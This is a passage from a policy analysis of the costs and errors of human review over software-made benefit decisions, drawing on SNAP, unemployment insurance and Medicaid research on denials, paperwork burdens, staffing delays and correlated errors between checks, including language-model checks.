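Reviewers also spend 10 minutes on each of the riskiest 5% of approvals, or about 752 hours for 4,510 cases. If this group contains half of the wrongful approvals and reviewers catch 70% of those, they prevent 700 wrongful approvals, at about 1.1 hours of review each.

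| | Staff hours | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful approvals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Software with both checks | 5,652 | 540 | 1,300 |
| People process every claim | 50,000 | 540 | 600 |

The last row assumes that people spend 30 minutes on each claim, avoid 70% of the software's errors and make no new ones. Manual processing then prevents 700 more errors than the two checks, at about 63 hours for each additional error.

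The assumption that people add no new errors is optimistic. If they wrongly reverse just 1% of the correct decisions they look at, the month ends with about 2,100 errors under manual processing and about 1,960 with the two checks. Manual processing adds more of these errors because people handle every claim and so look at many more correct decisions.

### When the conclusion changes

At $40 an hour, averting a wrongful denial costs about $156 and averting a wrongful approval about $43. The average household on SNAP gets $344 a month (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026, *Food stamp enrollment plunges as Trump’s demand for more paperwork pushes poor*). Losing one month of food benefits to a wrongful denial would therefore cost that household more than twice what the payer would spend to prevent the denial.

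A payer short of staff might still check approvals first, because finding a wrongful approval takes fewer hours on average than finding a wrongful denial. That is the right order unless a wrongful denial does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a wrongful approval. Wrongly denying a claim for insulin could easily be that much worse than wrongly approving one, but wrongly denying a $50 refund probably would not be.

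| Changed assumption | Hours per error averted | Cost per error averted |
|---|---|---|
| Denials: none | 3.9 | $156 |
| Denials: reviews take 5 minutes and catch 10% of errors | 4.5 | $181 |
| Denials: software wrongly denies 0.2% of valid claims | 32 | $1,298 |
| Denials: reviewers catch 5% of errors | 54 | $2,178 |
| Approvals: none | 1.1 | $43 |
| Approvals: the risk score is no better than chance | 10.7 | $430 |

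The five-minute review costs only slightly more per wrongful denial prevented than the careful review, but it leaves 1,620 wrongful denials in place instead of 540. A payer should consider how many errors remain as well as the cost of preventing each one.

When the software is very accurate, reviewing every denial costs about $1,300 per error prevented, so the routing rule described earlier would exempt small denials based on clear facts.

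Manual processing of every claim is hard to justify under any of these assumptions. It would make sense only if a wrongful approval cost more than about $2,500 on average and people wrongly reversed fewer than about one in 120 correct decisions. Even then, extending the 10-minute check to every approval would prevent the same 700 errors at about a third of the cost, if the shorter check still caught 70%.

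### Two checks can miss the same errors

A payer that isn't satisfied with a 70% catch rate may add a second check. If each check misses 30% of errors and the misses are independent, both miss:

0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

Of the 1,800 wrongful denials, 162 would remain. But if both checks miss the same cases, they still miss 30%, or 540, and the second check has achieved nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. With ρ as the correlation between the two checks' misses, the share that both miss is:

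0.09 + (0.21 × ρ)

Using a second language model to check the first is cheap, but both may well fail on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with older Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In the formula, a correlation of 0.77 gives a joint miss rate of about 25%, compared with 11% to 15% for the human range. These rates are only a rough guide, because forecasting differs from reading claims and the paper correlated the sizes of errors, not missed cases.

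Using a more accurate second model to check the first may not help, because both may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

People also miss the same errors, usually because they work from the same evidence, as Michigan's fraud investigators did with averaged wages. Two reviewers who read the same file will both miss the home care aide's undisclosed weekend job. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may agree without checking it, and two reviewers who follow the same faulty manual will make the same error even if they work independently.

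The second check should use something the first did not, such as a call to the employer, a different database or a few lines of ordinary code that compare a number with its label. A payer can measure how often both checks miss the same error by planting 100 errors and running both checks on each. If each check misses 30 errors and about nine of those are the same, the checks are close to independent. If 25 are the same, the payer should replace one of the checks.

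### Delay

Checks cause delay when a payer adds them without enough staff. The two checks in the example need 5,652 hours of work a month. If the payer has staff for only 4,200 hours, the backlog grows by 1,452 hours every month, and after six months a new case waits more than two months.

Arizona tightened its SNAP checks while it was losing staff. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the number of eligibility workers fell from 1,370 in July 2024 to 880 a year later, and that 18,000 of an estimated 54,000 applications and renewals in process were taking more than 30 days. Enrollment fell by 55%, or more than 400,000 people, between April 2025 and April 2026.

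Arizona attributes the drop in enrollment largely to its own trouble meeting new federal requirements, including extra verification, which it said created "real barriers for applicants". ProPublica likewise concluded from interviews that efforts to comply and cuts to the agency had led the state to deny eligible people. Stricter work rules also removed people who no longer qualified, and a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation told Mulvihill and colleagues that enrollment was naturally declining from its pandemic peak. But those two explanations apply across the country, where enrollment fell by 13%, so they can't account for most of Arizona's decline.

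LaDiamond Lopez, a mother of two in Phoenix, lost her benefits in January after officials asked for more proof of her income and household. She got former employers to sign forms, added her children to her lease and skipped meals so the children could eat. The state approved her at the end of May, then asked for more documents.

A payer should still review denials, because someone whom the software has wrongly denied would wait much longer for an appeal than for a review. The delay from a check matters most for valid claims that would have been approved without it, as patients under Medicare's WISeR pilot found. A payer should therefore make sure it has the staff to do a check before adding it.

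### Paperwork

Requests for documents and interviews stop many people who qualify. NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* gives the outcomes of SNAP applications in Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019:

| Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 43.5% |
| Denied for a missed interview | 33.7% |
| Denied for missing proof of income | 8.3% |
| Denied because the household was ineligible | 6.5% |
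| Denied for other reasons | 8.0% |

An experiment with 65,000 applicants in the same county shows that many people who missed the interview did qualify, though some may have realised that they didn't. The county normally assigned interview times without asking applicants when they were free. Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, found that letting randomly chosen applicants phone in at a time that suited them raised approvals by six percentage points, with the same eligibility rules and required documents.

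Timing also affects whether people renew their benefits. San Francisco randomly assigned renewal interviews to dates throughout the month, but everyone had the same deadline at the end of the month. People with earlier interviews had more time to reschedule or find documents, and their renewal rate was 11.4 percentage points higher (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, 2026, *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*).

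Homonoff and colleagues also linked both groups to credit records, which gives a rare measure of how procedural denials affect people's finances. After three years, people in Los Angeles who got SNAP only because of the flexible interview owed just under $2,000 less on their credit cards, and the share with an overdue account was 11 percentage points lower. If the hassle had mainly put off people with little need for help, removing it should have made little difference to their finances.

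Having to prove that you meet a rule can be a barrier separate from the rule itself. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) found that work requirements increased denials for incomplete paperwork. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities puts the overall denial rate at 65% with the requirements and 60% without them, and attributes the whole difference to procedural denials. *Screening Out the Needy*, which used data from five states, found that the requirements cut participation by 7% without increasing work and disproportionately excluded people with low incomes.

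In the worked example, suppose the payer asks everyone it is about to approve for one more document, and 5% of the valid claimants never send it:

88,200 × 0.05 = 4,410 wrongful denials

That is more than the 3,800 errors the software made with no checks. If the payer asks only the riskiest 5%, it loses about 176 valid claimants. It would lose fewer if reviewers first looked for the answer in the file.

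### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Official audits find many errors in US benefit programmes that rely heavily on staff. For unemployment insurance, federal rules require auditors to sample at least 150 denials of each main type in every state each year and conduct new interviews. O’Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that roughly 10% to 15% of each type of denial has usually been wrong since 2011. In 2023, 11.26% of denials for insufficient past earnings were wrong nationally, compared with 25.58% in California and 34.81% in Georgia.

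The USDA Food and Nutrition Service found that 17% of SNAP denials, suspensions and terminations were inaccurate. It also found mistakes in 17% of requests for verification, so the checks themselves often go wrong. These figures come from systems in which staff and software work together, so they don't measure human error alone. But they do show that the existing process is too error-prone to justify expecting perfection from software.

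The worked example seems optimistic. About 18% of its software's denials are wrong, close to the SNAP figure, but only 6% are wrong after review. If reviewers left 11% wrong, as in unemployment insurance, they would catch about 44% of wrongful denials, and averting each one would take 6.2 hours. This comparison is loose because the share of denials that are wrong also depends on how many invalid claims arrive.

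Collecting more documents from claimants can't fix the agency's own mistakes. State agencies were responsible for more than half of SNAP's payment errors by value in fiscal 2022, according to CBPP. Iowa HHS (2026), by its own account, has kept the state's payment error rate below 6% through clearer policies, staff training and better case review. Its record on denials is weaker, with a case and procedural error rate (CAPER) of 45.7% in fiscal 2024, slightly above the national rate.

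### When automation helps people enroll

Some automation brings in eligible people whom a manual process would lose. Massachusetts once offered free health insurance to its poorest residents through several insurers. The state asked approved applicants to choose a plan and automatically assigned one to anyone who didn't reply. *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025) found that new enrollment immediately fell by 33% when the state stopped automatic assignment in 2010, and recovered when the state briefly restored it.

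The people who dropped out were younger, healthier and poorer than those who chose a plan. Leaving them out saved little because they cost less to insure. This weakens a possible economic argument for the extra step, which is that it excluded people who valued insurance less. Shepard and Wagner estimate that an extra $1 million covers 55% to 66% more people through automatic enrollment than through larger subsidies.

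This is strong evidence for automation, but not for skipping validation. Massachusetts had already checked eligibility, and a person's choice of plan added no evidence about whether they qualified.

Indiana's automation had the opposite effect. In 2007 the state hired IBM to replace local caseworkers with online forms and call centres, though state employees still made the final decisions. The system reached 59 of 92 counties before the state halted the expansion in 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the rest and found that after one year enrollment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid. One missing document could lead to a denial, even if the claimant had sent it and it was among thousands still unprocessed.

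The programmes differed mainly because of renewals. Families on cash welfare had to renew every six months and report changes in between, whereas people on Medicaid typically renewed once a year. This is a bad sign for the move to six-monthly Medicaid renewals in 2027. Wu and Meyer also found that the people lost at application were less needy than average, but those lost at renewal were needier. So if a payer must ask claimants for something, it is probably safer to ask when they apply and rely on its own data when they renew.

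### Who does the work

Checks that take only the agency's time avoid most of the harm that paperwork causes. The table groups common checks by who must act.

| Check | Extra work for | Main risk to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an entry with a document already in the file | Agency | A short wait |
| Searching the mail and uploads before closing a case | Agency | None, if benefits continue |
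| Reviewing a proposed denial | Agency | A longer wait for a new applicant |
| Certificate stating why a job ended | Employer | A false or disputed reason |
| Interview | Agency and claimant | Denial for a missed call |
| Request for a document | Claimant, then agency | Denial when the reply is late or lost |
| More frequent renewals | Agency and claimant | More chances to lose benefits |

The employer's certificate would address a weakness in unemployment insurance, where agencies must often pay before they can verify why someone lost a job. Improper payments reached $6 billion in 2024, or 15.9% of the total. *Separation anxiety* (Raderman and McCabe, 2025) recommends that the US adopt a system like Canada's, which requires employers to report why a job ended. An employer can have its own reasons to blame the worker, so the worker would still need a chance to respond.

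Agencies also leave some of their own checks undone. Many states must consider a worker's more recent wages if her earlier wages are too low to qualify. According to O'Rourke, only 39% of people denied for low earnings in those states received a decision on that second test, which could have shown that some of them were eligible.
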